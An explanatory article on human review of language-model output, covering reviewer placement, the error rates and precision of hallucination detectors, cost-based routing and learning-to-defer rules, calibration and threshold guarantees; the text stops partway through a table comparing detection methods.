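# Human review of language-model output: routing, feedback loops and the error rates of hallucination detectors

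## Where people review model output, and the error rates that matter

A large language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Organisations use these models to answer customers, summarise documents and write code, usually as one step in a pipeline. The pipeline takes in a request, often looks up relevant documents, has the model write an answer, may check the answer automatically, and passes it to a customer, an employee or another program. Many organisations also have people check some of the answers, and use automatic detectors to decide which ones.

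Model output still needs human review after launch, even if the model was tested beforehand. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, points out that a model can respond differently to the same input at different times, and that benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) do not measure what happens once the model is part of a larger workflow. One mistake can also cause others later in the workflow. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the Singapore government's guidance on AI systems that take actions, gives the example of an invented inventory figure that leads later steps to order far too much or too little.

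### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a statement in a model's output that is false, or that lacks support in the source it should rest on. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) has examples of plain falsehood. One answer lists the airplane, the automobile and the "chromoflare device" as three important inventions of the twentieth century, and no such device exists. Another puts the number of EU states that use the euro at 19, where the annotators' correct figure was 20. (Bulgaria's entry in January 2026 made it 21, so the correction has gone out of date too.)

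Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium* that a statement can be correct but unsupported by the text supplied, or supported by that text but wrong about the world. Suppose a shop's policy document gives customers 14 days to return goods, and a model working from that document tells a customer 30. The answer would be unfaithful to its source even if the shop had since changed its policy to 30 days without updating the document.

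Any error rate for a hallucination detector depends on how hallucination is defined and on the reference labels, which are the verdicts (usually from human annotators) that the scorer treats as correct. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested programs that look for invented references in academic papers. A real paper cited with the wrong conference is a borderline case. When the researchers re-scored their results to count flags on real works with wrong details as false positives, a different program ranked first.

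### Why people cannot read everything

There can be too much model output for people to review all of it. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes customer service at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, where about 38,000 workers handled up to one million chats a day during big promotions. In 2024 Alibaba let a language-model system conduct fewer than 10% of these chats and assigned a worker to supervise each one. The workers still could not watch everything, so the company added algorithms that flagged chats at risk of going wrong.

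Software development has better records of what happens when output grows faster than the number of people checking it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a company whose management had asked engineers to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes grew 3.1-fold from its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold. The share of changes reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from roughly 19% of changes to 84%. The share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise, so there is no sign of a sudden collapse in quality, though He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects. The study covers one company, and code rather than prose, but the pressure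 on reviewers does not seem specific to code.

Requiring a person to sign off on every output does not solve the problem either. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, warns that review of each output becomes a formality when reviewers have too much to read or the text is fluent enough. Singapore's IMDA guidance links continuous approval to alert fatigue and to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A reviewer's approval therefore does not show that they paid attention to the output. Controlled experiments can measure how often reviewers miss errors.

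### Five places to put the reviewer

An organisation has to decide where its limited reading time goes. The table sets out five placements, which it can combine.

| Placement | Delay | Labels it produces | Errors the reviewer never sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every draft | Every answer waits for a person | A verdict on every output, often with a corrected text | None in principle; the losses are errors the reviewer reads and overlooks |
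| Checking only flagged outputs before release | Flagged answers wait; the others go out at once | Verdicts on flagged outputs only | Every hallucination that the detector does not flag |
| Taking over cases the model hands on | The user waits for a person, often in mid-conversation | The person's answer beside the model's failed attempt | Wrong answers that trigger no handover |
| Checking samples after release | None | Verdicts on a sample, which can include unflagged outputs | Errors outside the sample; those inside it have already reached users |
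| Deciding complaints | None before release; any remedy comes after the user has objected | Verdicts on disputed outputs | Errors that nobody notices or reports |

Approving every draft may be the safe choice for a small number of high-stakes documents. A lawyer writing on Mondaq calls it the only form of control that directly addresses a claim's accuracy before the claim does damage, but also the slowest, most expensive and least scalable. That opinion comes without data, but the capacity figures from Alibaba and from He and colleagues also suggest that this approach scales poorly.

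The labels column matters because organisations use reviewers' verdicts and corrections to re-tune the detector or retrain the model, which is known as a feedback loop. Handovers are a rich source of this data. In the customer-service system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), a support worker who takes over a conversation sees the customer's question, the model's attempted response and the evidence behind it. The system records the worker's choice as the preferred response and the model's mistake as the rejected one, for use in later training studies. But these records cover only conversations that the model failed to resolve. Similarly, a team that checks only flagged outputs learns how many flags were right but not how many errors the detector missed. To estimate that, somebody has to read an unflagged sample, a random selection of the outputs that the detector passed.

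Complaints are easy to collect but probably miss many hallucinations. We have no direct count of unreported hallucinations, but data from Taobao's customer service suggest that a customer's silence is weak evidence that the answer was right. Wang and colleagues found that customers rated only 17% of chats, while 43% were followed by another contact from the customer about the same issue within seven days. A repeat contact doesn't prove that the answer was wrong, and people rather than the model handled most of those chats.

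### The four outcomes of a detector

A detector automatically scores how likely an output, or part of one, is to contain a hallucination. Some detectors compare the answer with its source, and others use a second model to judge it. The operator sets a threshold, and the detector flags each output that scores above it as a "positive". Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed errors.

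Take a pipeline that produces 10,000 answers a day, of which 3% contain a hallucination. That makes 300 hallucinated answers and 9,700 sound ones. Suppose the detector fails to flag 20% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Every answer then falls into one of four groups:

- 240 hallucinated answers that the detector flags (true positives)
- 60 hallucinated answers that it misses (false negatives)
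- 970 sound answers that it flags (false positives, or false alarms)
- 8,730 sound answers that it passes (true negatives)

The usual rates are all fractions of these counts, and most of the confusion about them comes from the denominators.

| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Hallucinated outputs ÷ all outputs | 300 ÷ 10,000 = 3% |
| False positive rate | False positives ÷ all sound outputs | 970 ÷ 9,700 = 10% |
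| False negative rate | False negatives ÷ all hallucinated outputs | 60 ÷ 300 = 20% |
| Recall | True positives ÷ all hallucinated outputs (one minus the false negative rate) | 240 ÷ 300 = 80% |
| Precision | True positives ÷ all flagged outputs | 240 ÷ 1,210 = about 20% |

Papers differ in what they call a "positive." *HalluScan* (2026) follows the common convention, in which a positive is an item flagged as a hallucination and precision is the fraction of flagged items that really are hallucinations. *RAL2M* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reverses this. Its system sends customers only answers that people have already verified, and language models judge whether a stored answer fits the question. A positive is an answer that the system accepts and sends. The paper's "false positive rate" is therefore the rate at which ill-fitting answers get through, which is the false negative rate under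 the common convention. Comparing false positive rates across the two conventions would mean comparing missed errors with false alarms. Readers can tell which convention a paper uses by checking whether the system holds back a positive or sends it.

### Why most flags can be false

In the example, four in five flags are wrong, even though the detector's false positive rate is 10%. That rate is the share of sound answers that the detector flags. Sound answers outnumber hallucinated ones by about 32 to 1, so the detector wrongly flags 970 sound answers and correctly flags 240 hallucinated ones.

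Overall accuracy hides this completely. The detector classifies 89.7% of answers correctly, and a detector that never flagged anything would score 97%.

The flags still help reviewers find hallucinations. A person who read 1,210 answers at random would expect to find about 36 hallucinations, while a person who reads the 1,210 flagged answers finds up to 240. Of the 8,790 unflagged answers, 60 are wrong, or 0.68%, compared with 3% before screening. If each answer takes three minutes to check, which is optimistic for many tasks, the flagged answers take about 60 hours a day, and 48 of those hours are spent on answers with nothing wrong in them. Reading all 10,000 would take 500 hours.

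The general formula, which *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives for detectors of artificial images and video, applies to any detector:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

In that review's example, 1% of items are synthetic, recall is 90% and the false positive rate is 1%, yet only about 48% of flags are right. The calculation is easier with odds. The odds that a flag is right equal the odds that any output is hallucinated, multiplied by recall divided by the false positive rate. For the 10,000 answers, that is 3 to 97 times 8, or 24 to 97, so again about 20% of flags are right.

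If the model improves until only 0.5% of its answers contain a hallucination, and the detector stays the same, there are 50 hallucinated answers a day. The detector catches 40, misses 10 and raises 995 false alarms. Users are better off, since only 0.11% of unflagged answers are now wrong. Reviewers have almost as much to read as before, 1,035 flags a day instead of 1,210, but precision drops from about 20% to 3.9%, so they find one real error in every 26 flags instead of one in five. To bring precision back to 20% at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.6%.

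*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports measurements of this effect for a detector of economic events in price data, not of hallucinations, applied to three lists of candidate dates. When every candidate was a real event, none of the detections were false. When 82% of candidates were real, 9% of detections were false, and when 10.5% were real, 82% of detections were false. Across the three lists combined, 59% of detections were false, which does not describe the detector's performance on any one list.

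Benchmarks for hallucination detectors are easy to misread in the same way, because many contain far more hallucinations than live traffic does. In the main test set that Kim and colleagues used, 54% of the references were hallucinated. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 48% of those and flagged 5% of the genuine references, so about 92% of its flags on that set were correct (calculated from their rates). Kim and colleagues take 2% as a realistic share for conference submissions. At that rate, about 16% of Gemini's flags would be correct, the highest precision among the independent checkers they tested. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% of hallucinated references but flagged 70% of genuine ones, so at a 2% base rate fewer than 3% of its flags would be correct, hardly better than picking references at random. Kim and colleagues conclude that whether a checker is usable depends more on its false positive rate than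 on its recall, since a person has to look at every flag. They add that this assumes a conference short of reviewers' time.

The rates in the 10,000-answer example are invented, but they are within the range of published ones. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compares a detector of wrong figures in financial text with the consensus of human annotators on 50 samples. For overt errors, the detector had a false positive rate of 13.0% and a false negative rate of 1.1%. For another of the three levels of error, it missed about 46%. Six of the seven false alarms on overt errors involved numbers that the model had copied correctly from the source, but in a format such as "$X million" that triggered the detector. The counts exclude cases where the annotators disagreed, so the detector's real error rates are probably somewhat higher.

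A detector can have high precision even when errors are rare. *HalluPeer* (2026) includes a test on 1,161 authentic peer reviews of scientific papers, 20 of which (1.7%) contained hallucinations. A detector trained for the task found all 20, but its false positive rate was 22.1%, so only about 7% of the 272 reviews it flagged contained hallucinations. Claude Opus 4.7, prompted without special training, found 17 of the 20 with a false positive rate of 0.3%, or about three false alarms. Finding the other three with the trained detector meant reading about 250 more reviews. That difference in workload is much more reliable than the difference in recall, which rests on only three cases and could easily change in another sample.

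## Theory: when an output is worth a person's time

Reading 250 extra peer reviews to find three more hallucinations is worthwhile only if missing those hallucinations would do enough damage to justify the reading time. Chow analysed this trade-off in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), deriving the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that has the option to decline to answer, known as the reject option.

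Chow's rule expresses the penalty for declining to answer as a fraction of the penalty for a wrong answer. The system should decline whenever its chance of being wrong is higher than that fraction. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of two possible answers. If the penalty for declining is 0.2 times the penalty for an error, the system answers only when its estimated chance of being right is above 80%. It answers at 88% just as it does at 96%, so the estimate only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold.

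When a system declines to decide on a language model's output and sends it to a person, the losses include the person's time and any mistakes they make. It helps to consider these separately.

### What a review costs and what it prevents

The routing rule needs four quantities:

- p, the probability that the output is wrong
- h, the harm done by releasing a wrong output
- c, the catch rate, or the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects or stops
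- r, the cost of one review

If the organisation releases the output unchecked, the expected harm is p·h. If someone reviews it first, the organisation pays r, and the expected harm falls to p·(1 − c)·h because the reviewer still misses some errors. Review is worth the money when the harm it prevents exceeds its cost:

p·c·h > r, or equivalently p > r ÷ (c·h)

Suppose a review costs $3 (five minutes at $36 an hour), a released error does $100 of harm, and reviewers catch 70% of errors. Review is then worthwhile when the probability of an error exceeds 3 ÷ (0.7 × 100), or about 4.3%. With a perfect reviewer the threshold would be 3%, the same as in Chow's rule when the cost of declining is 0.03.

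Reviewers also spoil sound answers, for example by "correcting" a figure that was right. Let b be the chance of this, and suppose for now that a spoiled answer does as much harm as a hallucination. Review now pays when

p·c·h − (1 − p)·b·h > r, or equivalently p > (r + b·h) ÷ ((c + b)·h)

With b = 0.02, the threshold rises from 4.3% to 6.9%. The table shows how the threshold changes with the other quantities when a review costs $3.

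| Harm of an error (h) | Catch rate (c) | Chance of spoiling a sound answer (b) | Review when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1.0 | 0 | 3.0% |
| $100 | 0.7 | 0 | 4.3% |
| $100 | 0.7 | 0.02 | 6.9% |
| $100 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 13.0% |
| $10 | 0.7 | 0.02 | 44.4% |
| $1,000 | 0.7 | 0.02 | 3.2% |

Higher stakes lower the threshold, but never below b ÷ (b + c), which is 2.8% in the last row. Below that limit, reviewers spoil more answers than they fix, so review does net harm however high the stakes are. The limit assumes that spoiling a correct answer does as much harm as letting a wrong one through. But blocking a correct answer may only mean that the customer has to ask again, in which case the spoiling term should have its own, smaller h.

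In the pipeline with 10,000 answers a day and 300 hallucinations, reviewing everything would cost $30,000 a day. Reviewers would catch 210 hallucinations but spoil 194 of the 9,700 sound answers, leaving the output hardly better. Reviewing only the 1,210 flagged answers costs $3,630. Reviewers then catch 168 hallucinations, which prevents $16,800 of harm, and spoil about 19 sound answers, which causes $1,940 of harm. The organisation gains about $11,200 a day after review costs.

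At a base rate of 0.5%, the detector's precision of 3.9% is below even the 4.3% threshold, so reading all the flags costs more than it's worth. The highest-scoring flags may still be worth reading. The operator should raise the detector's score threshold until the lowest-scoring flag is just worth the $3 it costs to read, because average precision can be acceptable even when many of the flags aren't worth reading.

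### Errors that pass both the detector and the reviewer

The detector in the example misses 20% of hallucinations, but more than 20% reach users. The pipeline stops a hallucination only if the detector flags it and the reviewer then catches it:

combined miss rate = 1 − recall × catch rate

With a detector recall of 0.8 and a reviewer catch rate of 0.7, the combined miss rate is 44%. The detector misses 60 of the 300 hallucinations, and reviewers overlook 72 of the 240 that it flags, so 132 reach users. Even a perfect detector would leave 30% uncaught with these reviewers.

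Ten more points of recall would lower the combined miss rate to 37%, and ten more points of catch rate would lower it to 36%. The two improvements are worth about the same here, but lowering the detector's threshold to gain recall also gives reviewers more false alarms to read. Raising the catch rate may require longer reviews or better-trained reviewers.

The catch rate in this formula has to be measured on hallucinations that the detector flagged. A rate measured on all hallucinations would be too low if the detector mostly flags blatant errors, which people also notice easily, and too high if it mostly flags subtle ones.

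### Learning to defer

The rule so far uses one catch rate for every output. But reviewers are better at some outputs than others, so sending them the ones the model is least sure about can be a mistake. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right about an obscure drug interaction, and a general support worker has a 50% chance. On a refund question, the model has a 90% chance and the worker 99%. If the worker can take only one question, routing on low confidence gives them the drug question, for an average accuracy of 70%. Giving them the refund question instead raises the average to nearly 80%.

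Learning to defer trains the router to find the cases where the person does better than the model. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the basic rule, which is to defer when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. This rule ignores the cost of the person's time. With costs included, the router defers when (p − q)·h > r, where q is the person's chance of being wrong.

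For someone reviewing a draft, q equals p·(1 − c) + (1 − p)·b. Substituting this gives the earlier rule, but with c and b estimated for each kind of output. Applying the research this way is difficult because most of it has people answer from scratch by choosing from a fixed list of labels, while a reviewer reads a fluent draft and may be swayed by it. Someone who answers a question well may therefore not be equally good at checking an answer to it.

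Training a router requires past cases that include the input, the correct answer and the person's answer. The aim is to minimise the number of errors made by whichever of the two, model or person, handles each case. Standard training methods can't minimise that count directly, because it jumps between whole numbers, so researchers use a smooth substitute. In the version that Mou and colleagues build on, "defer" is an extra option beside the ordinary labels. Training raises the score of the correct label on every case, and of "defer" on cases the person got right. The trained system defers when "defer" has the highest score.

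Training with several early substitute loss functions could fail to find a flawless combination of model and router even when one was available, according to Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025). They propose substitutes without this problem for systems that can defer to several experts.

#### Training the model and router together or separately

One-stage methods train the model and the router together, so the model can specialise in the cases it will keep. Two-stage methods leave a finished model unchanged and train only the router. Alves, Leitão and colleagues argue against joint training for practical use in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), because if too few staff are available, the model has to answer the cases that training allowed it to neglect.

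Cost is another reason to use the two-stage approach with language models. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* that retraining a family of large models alongside a router can be prohibitively expensive, and that outsiders sometimes have access only to the finished models. An organisation that rents its model from a supplier will usually have to use the two-stage approach.

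#### Choosing among several reviewers

The drug question in the example should probably go to a pharmacist, so the router may have to choose who reviews an output as well as whether anyone does. Cortes and colleagues found that when a router chooses among fixed models and one model is best on most inputs, the router tends to overuse that model and neglect the specialists. It may do little better than always picking the same model.

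With people, there is also a limit on how much each can do. If one analyst is better than the model and all her colleagues at everything, a case-by-case rule sends her the entire workload. Alves and colleagues avoid this by assigning cases in batches, such as a day's work:

1. A classifier estimates the probability that each case is fraudulent.
2. Another model estimates each analyst's chance of being right on each case. It needs only one analyst's past decision per case, whereas most earlier methods required every analyst to have judged every case.
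3. A solver assigns the whole batch so as to minimise the expected cost of errors while respecting each analyst's capacity.

The researchers tested this with nine simulated analysts on synthetic bank-account applications, 1.1% of which were fraudulent. An alert model screened the applications first, much as a hallucination detector screens answers. Their method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. This result is encouraging for batch assignment, but the researchers chose the formula that generated the analysts' mistakes, and real analysts may be harder to predict.

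Collecting the training data costs money too. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that keeps a set of candidate routers and queries an expert mainly on cases where the candidates disagree. It consults at most one expert per case, and gives more weight to answers from cases that were unlikely to be selected, so that the selection doesn't bias the result. The method matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the queries. Its budget limits only the queries made during training, not the number of outputs people can review once the system is running.

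### When working hours set the threshold

Many teams have a fixed number of reviewers and can't buy another $3 review for every output the rule flags. At five minutes each, reviewing 1,210 flagged outputs takes about 101 hours, or a full eight-hour day for nearly 13 people. A team with 60 hours can read 720 outputs, so it should rank them by how likely they are to be wrong and read the top 720. The threshold is then the score of the 720th output in that ranking.

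Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, proved that this has the same form as the cost-based rule. They compared three goals:

- minimising total cost when each rejected case has a price
- accepting as many cases as possible while keeping the error rate among them below a target
- minimising the error rate among accepted cases when the system has to accept a fixed share

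All three lead to the same strategy, which ranks cases by expected loss and rejects those above a threshold. They differ only in where they set the threshold and in how they choose randomly among cases exactly on it. A team with a fixed number of review hours therefore doesn't need exact probabilities, as long as its scores rank the outputs correctly.

The cost rule can still help decide whether the team is the right size. If the 720th output has a 12% chance of being wrong, reviewing it costs $3 and prevents $8.40 of expected harm (ignoring spoiled answers), so hiring more reviewers would pay. If the chance is only 2%, the review prevents just $1.40 of expected harm, and the last hours of reviewing each day cost more than they save.

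When outputs differ in harm or length, the team should rank them by the expected harm prevented per minute of review. A medical answer might have a 2% chance of being wrong, cause $5,000 of harm if it is, and take 20 minutes to review. At a catch rate of 0.7, reviewing it prevents $3.50 of expected harm per minute. A shipping answer might have a 20% chance of being wrong, cause $20 of harm if it is, and take two minutes to review. At the same catch rate, reviewing it prevents $1.40 per minute. The team should review the medical answer first, even though it is a tenth as likely to be wrong.

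#### Queues

Outputs arrive unevenly and reviewers take breaks, so the 60 hours in a daily budget are not interchangeable. Lykouris and Weng (2024) studied this problem for social-media posts in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. In spring 2023, Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month. Lykouris and Weng show that fixed thresholds can be inefficient when the number of posts and the availability of reviewers vary, because they overload the queue at busy times and leave reviewers with too little useful work at quiet times.

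Their rule compares the harm the platform should expect over a post's lifetime if it relies on the automatic decision with the delay that adding the post to the review queue would cause. They estimate the delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. A post joins the queue only if the expected harm, suitably weighted, is larger. They prove that relying on AI alone or on people alone can produce losses that grow in proportion to how long posts stay in view, while losses under their rule grow no faster than the square root of that time.

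*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to language models. Its system defers an answer when the expected cost of an error exceeds the review fee plus the cost of lengthening the queue. If each waiting output costs 10 cents a minute and reviewers finish one every two minutes on average, adding a tenth output to a queue of nine costs $2 in waiting time, even if nothing else arrives. In the running example, that raises the cost of a review from $3 to $5 and the threshold from 4.3% to 7.1%.

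The system in this study also has to estimate the model's accuracy at each level of confidence, and it gets the correct answer only when it defers to a person. If the model does well on the first few answers at some level, a naive system starts releasing all answers at that level and so collects no further data to show that the early results were luck. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, which sends answers at a confidence level with few reviews to people until enough reviews have come back. This takes review time away from riskier outputs, but the system can correct an overestimate of the model's accuracy only through such reviews.

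#### Reviewers who tire

A reviewer's accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning, so false alarms rose from about 17% to 28% of healthy cases. When reviewing model output, the equivalent would be a rise in b. In the table above, when c falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and b doubles to 0.04, the threshold nearly doubles, from 6.9% to 13%.

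*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that accounts for the reviewer's fatigue. It assumes the person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines as cases accumulate. Each case sent to the person adds to the workload, so it can be better to save the person for harder cases later. Training also keeps the person's share of the work within set limits.

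Mou and colleagues' router uses the reviewer's recent record of right and wrong decisions instead of assuming that accuracy follows a particular curve. It could therefore respond to a recovery after lunch, which Zhang and colleagues leave out of their model. But someone has to determine soon after the decisions whether they were right. In tests with simulated reviewers, both teams report better results than with routers that ignore changes in accuracy. These tests show that a router can exploit fatigue patterns when they exist, but not how much a real review team would gain.

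### Calibrated scores

With a fixed budget, a detector only has to rank outputs correctly, but the cost rule compares p with a number such as 4.3%, so the scores have to be calibrated. A detector's scores are calibrated if, among outputs that score 5%, about 5% are wrong, and likewise for other scores. Many detectors produce scores between 0 and 1 that look like probabilities but are not calibrated.

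To test calibration, an operator groups outputs by score, has people check a sample from each group, and compares the group's average score with the share they found to be wrong. If people find errors in 6% of the outputs scoring around 30%, the operator can treat a score of 30% as a 6% probability of error.

The low scores matter for a threshold near 4.3%, but they are the hardest to check. If people check 100 outputs in a group and find four errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 1% to 10%, which is too wide to show whether the group is worth reviewing.

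*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of data. An operator could set separate thresholds for legal and shipping questions, for example, if the same detector score corresponds to a different chance of error in each.

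A detector's calibration can also become outdated when the base rate of hallucination changes. Suppose the rate falls from 3% to 0.5%, while the detector scores hallucinated and sound answers as before. A score that used to mean a 10% chance of error now means a chance of about 1.8%. An operator who keeps using the old probabilities will send people outputs that no longer need review.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

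An operator can also choose a threshold from labelled data without trusting the scores as probabilities. The aim is a claim such as "with 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of the outputs we release unreviewed are wrong." Franc and colleagues credit Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) with a method of this kind, which finds a threshold from a finite sample. A basic version works as follows:

1. Choose the highest acceptable error rate among released outputs, here 1%, and the confidence level, here 95%.
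2. Draw a random sample of outputs from live traffic and have people check them all, whatever the detector's verdict. The sample should contain nothing used to train the detector.
3. Pick a candidate threshold and keep only the sampled outputs that would be released under it.
4. Count the errors among them and calculate an upper bound on the true error rate.
5. Accept the threshold if the upper bound is no higher than 1%.

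The bound in step 4 comes from the binomial distribution. Suppose people check 300 outputs that would be released and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 4.9%, and a higher error rate would make it even less likely. The operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. When no errors are found, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of outputs checked. The same 1% bound requires checking 473 outputs if one error is found and 628 if two are found.

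A threshold that is good enough will often fail when tested on a small sample. In the 10,000-answer example, 0.68% of unflagged answers are wrong, which meets the 1% target. Yet a sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 13% of the time. With a sample of 5,000, the threshold would pass about three times in four, but checking that many outputs at five minutes each takes more than 400 hours.

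#### Trying several thresholds

An operator who tries ten thresholds and keeps whichever passes has ten chances to pass by luck, so the 95% confidence no longer holds. One remedy is to divide the 5% risk of a false claim among the ten tests. Each threshold then has to pass at 99.5% confidence, which requires 528 outputs without an error instead of about 300.

Alternatively, the operator can fix the order of the tests in advance. The operator starts with the strictest threshold that still releases enough outputs to test, moves to looser ones until one fails, and uses the last one that passed. Each test can use the full 5%, because the operator can wrongly accept a threshold only if the first unacceptable one in the sequence passes.

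*Trust or Escalate* (2024), by Jung, Brahman and Choi, uses this approach for LLM judges, which are language models that assess other models' output. The user chooses how often the judge's verdicts should agree with people's. The system then uses labelled examples to set how confident a judge must be for its verdict to be accepted. If a cheap judge isn't confident enough, the case goes to a stronger one. If no judge is confident enough, the system gives no verdict. An organisation could send those cases to people.

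#### Conformal methods

Conformal methods use the ranks of scores in a labelled sample. Suppose an operator wants the detector to miss no more than 10% of hallucinations and has 99 outputs that people have confirmed as hallucinated. The operator sorts them by score and flags every new output that scores at least as high as the tenth-lowest. If a new hallucination comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 10% chance of ranking among the ten lowest and being missed.

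This controls the false negative rate, whereas the binomial method above controls the error rate among released outputs. The 10% is also an average over the samples the operator might have drawn, so an unlucky set of 99 hallucinations can give a threshold that misses more than 10% of hallucinations. The binomial method accounts for this risk through its 95% confidence level.

#### What the guarantees assume

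Both methods assume that future outputs resemble the labelled sample. A new model version, a changed prompt or a new group of customers can break this assumption, and the old calculation doesn't detect it.

The guarantees also describe averages. The overall error rate can be 1% even if the rate on legal questions is 20%, provided that legal questions make up 5% of the released outputs and everything else is correct. An organisation that cares about legal answers has to label enough of them to test them separately.

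The labels also have to be right. If the people checking the sample notice only 70% of errors, finding none in 300 outputs supports an upper bound on the error rate of about 1.4% rather than 1%.

### Where p, h, c and b come from

The formulas work for any values of p, h, c and b, but the right values have to be estimated from data. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's optimal rule requires exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. An organisation can estimate p from labelled samples of its own traffic, with the uncertainty described above, and has to re-estimate it when the traffic or the model changes.

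The harm h is partly a matter of judgement. A wrong delivery date might cost a refund, but it's much harder to price a wrong answer about a medicine. An organisation that counts its refunds but not its customers' losses will set h too low and review too little.

The theoretical work is little help in estimating c and b. Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers see the truth about every post, and Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right. Alves, Mou, Zhang and their colleagues allow reviewers to make mistakes, but their reviewers are simulated. None of these studies measured how often real people catch the errors in a language model's draft or how often they spoil a good one. Measuring those rates requires experiments in which the researchers know where the errors are.

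## Benchmark tests: how often hallucination detectors are wrong

The running example uses made-up figures, with the detector catching 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flagging 10% of sound answers. To measure a real detector's error rates, researchers run it on a benchmark of outputs that people have labelled as sound or hallucinated, and count how often the detector and the labels disagree. The results vary so much with the kind of text that no single pair of rates describes a detector.

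### How the detectors work

Most detectors compare several answers to the same question, check the answer against its source, use another language model to judge it, or examine the internal states of the model that wrote it.

#### Comparing several answers

A model tends to give the same answer every time when its training data covered a fact well, and different answers when it is guessing. Semantic entropy, which Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, credit to Farquhar and colleagues (2024), turns this into a score:

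1. The system asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks its words.
2. A second model compares the answers in pairs and groups those that mean the same thing, so "in 1932" and "it opened in 1932" count as one answer.
3. The system calculates the entropy of the groups, which is −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group.
4. It flags the answer if the entropy is above a threshold.

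Suppose the system asks ten times when a museum opened. If nine answers are 1932 and one is 1935, the entropy is 0.33. If the answers are spread evenly over five different years, it is 1.61.

This method needs no source document, but generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one answer, and there are up to 45 pairs to compare. It also can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time. If a shop's chatbot always gives the return period as 30 days, the entropy is zero even if the actual period is 14 days.

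#### Checking the answer against its source

A source classifier is a fairly small model that reads the source, the question and the answer together and estimates whether the source supports each part of the answer. vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, describes one called HaluGate. In its example, a database lookup correctly returns that the Eiffel Tower was built in 1887–1889 and is 330 metres tall, but the language model's answer gives 1950 and 500 metres. The classifier assigns each word or word fragment in the answer a probability of being unsupported. It flags those above 0.8 and joins neighbouring ones into spans, which in this example are "1950" and "500 meters".

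Other classifiers score whole sentences, or split the answer into separate claims and test whether the source implies each one. All of them need the source but not the model that wrote the answer. They also take little compute. According to vLLM, HaluGate typically adds 76 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, though the time grows with the length of the source. A source classifier can't check an answer that has no source, and it will pass an error copied from the source.

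#### LLM judges

An LLM judge follows written instructions to look for unsupported or false statements. It can check an answer against a source or rely on its own knowledge, and the operator can change what it looks for by rewriting the instructions. According to vLLM, using GPT-4 as a judge costs 1 to 3 cents and takes two to five seconds per answer, though it gives these figures to promote its own faster alternative. Judging 10,000 answers a day would cost $100 to $300 a day, about the same as 33 to 100 human reviews at $3 each.

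Judges differ in how strict they are. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026), a study of a medical assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, compared several judges with doctors who had marked whether medical answers met particular criteria. Llama-4 Maverick missed 55% of the failures that the doctors found, and marked as failed 4% of the criteria that the doctors considered met. GPT-5 missed 18% of the failures but marked as failed 30% of the criteria that were met. Replacing one judge with another can therefore have much the same effect as moving a threshold. Overall agreement would have been a poor way to choose between them, because a judge that passed everything would have agreed with the doctors' consensus 85% of the time, more often than GPT-5 did.

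#### Probes of internal states

As a model writes, each layer of its network produces long lists of numbers called activations. To build a probe, researchers record the activations for answers that people have labelled, and train a small classifier to tell the sound answers from the hallucinated ones. The probe uses activations the model already produces as it writes, so it adds very little computation. Some methods also use the probabilities the model assigned to its words, or the pattern of its attention, meaning which earlier words it drew on for each new one.

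A probe needs access to the model's internal activations, which an organisation that rents a model from a supplier usually doesn't have. It also has to be retrained for each new model, because the same activations don't mean the same thing in a different network.

| Method | What it needs | Cost per answer | Errors it tends to miss |
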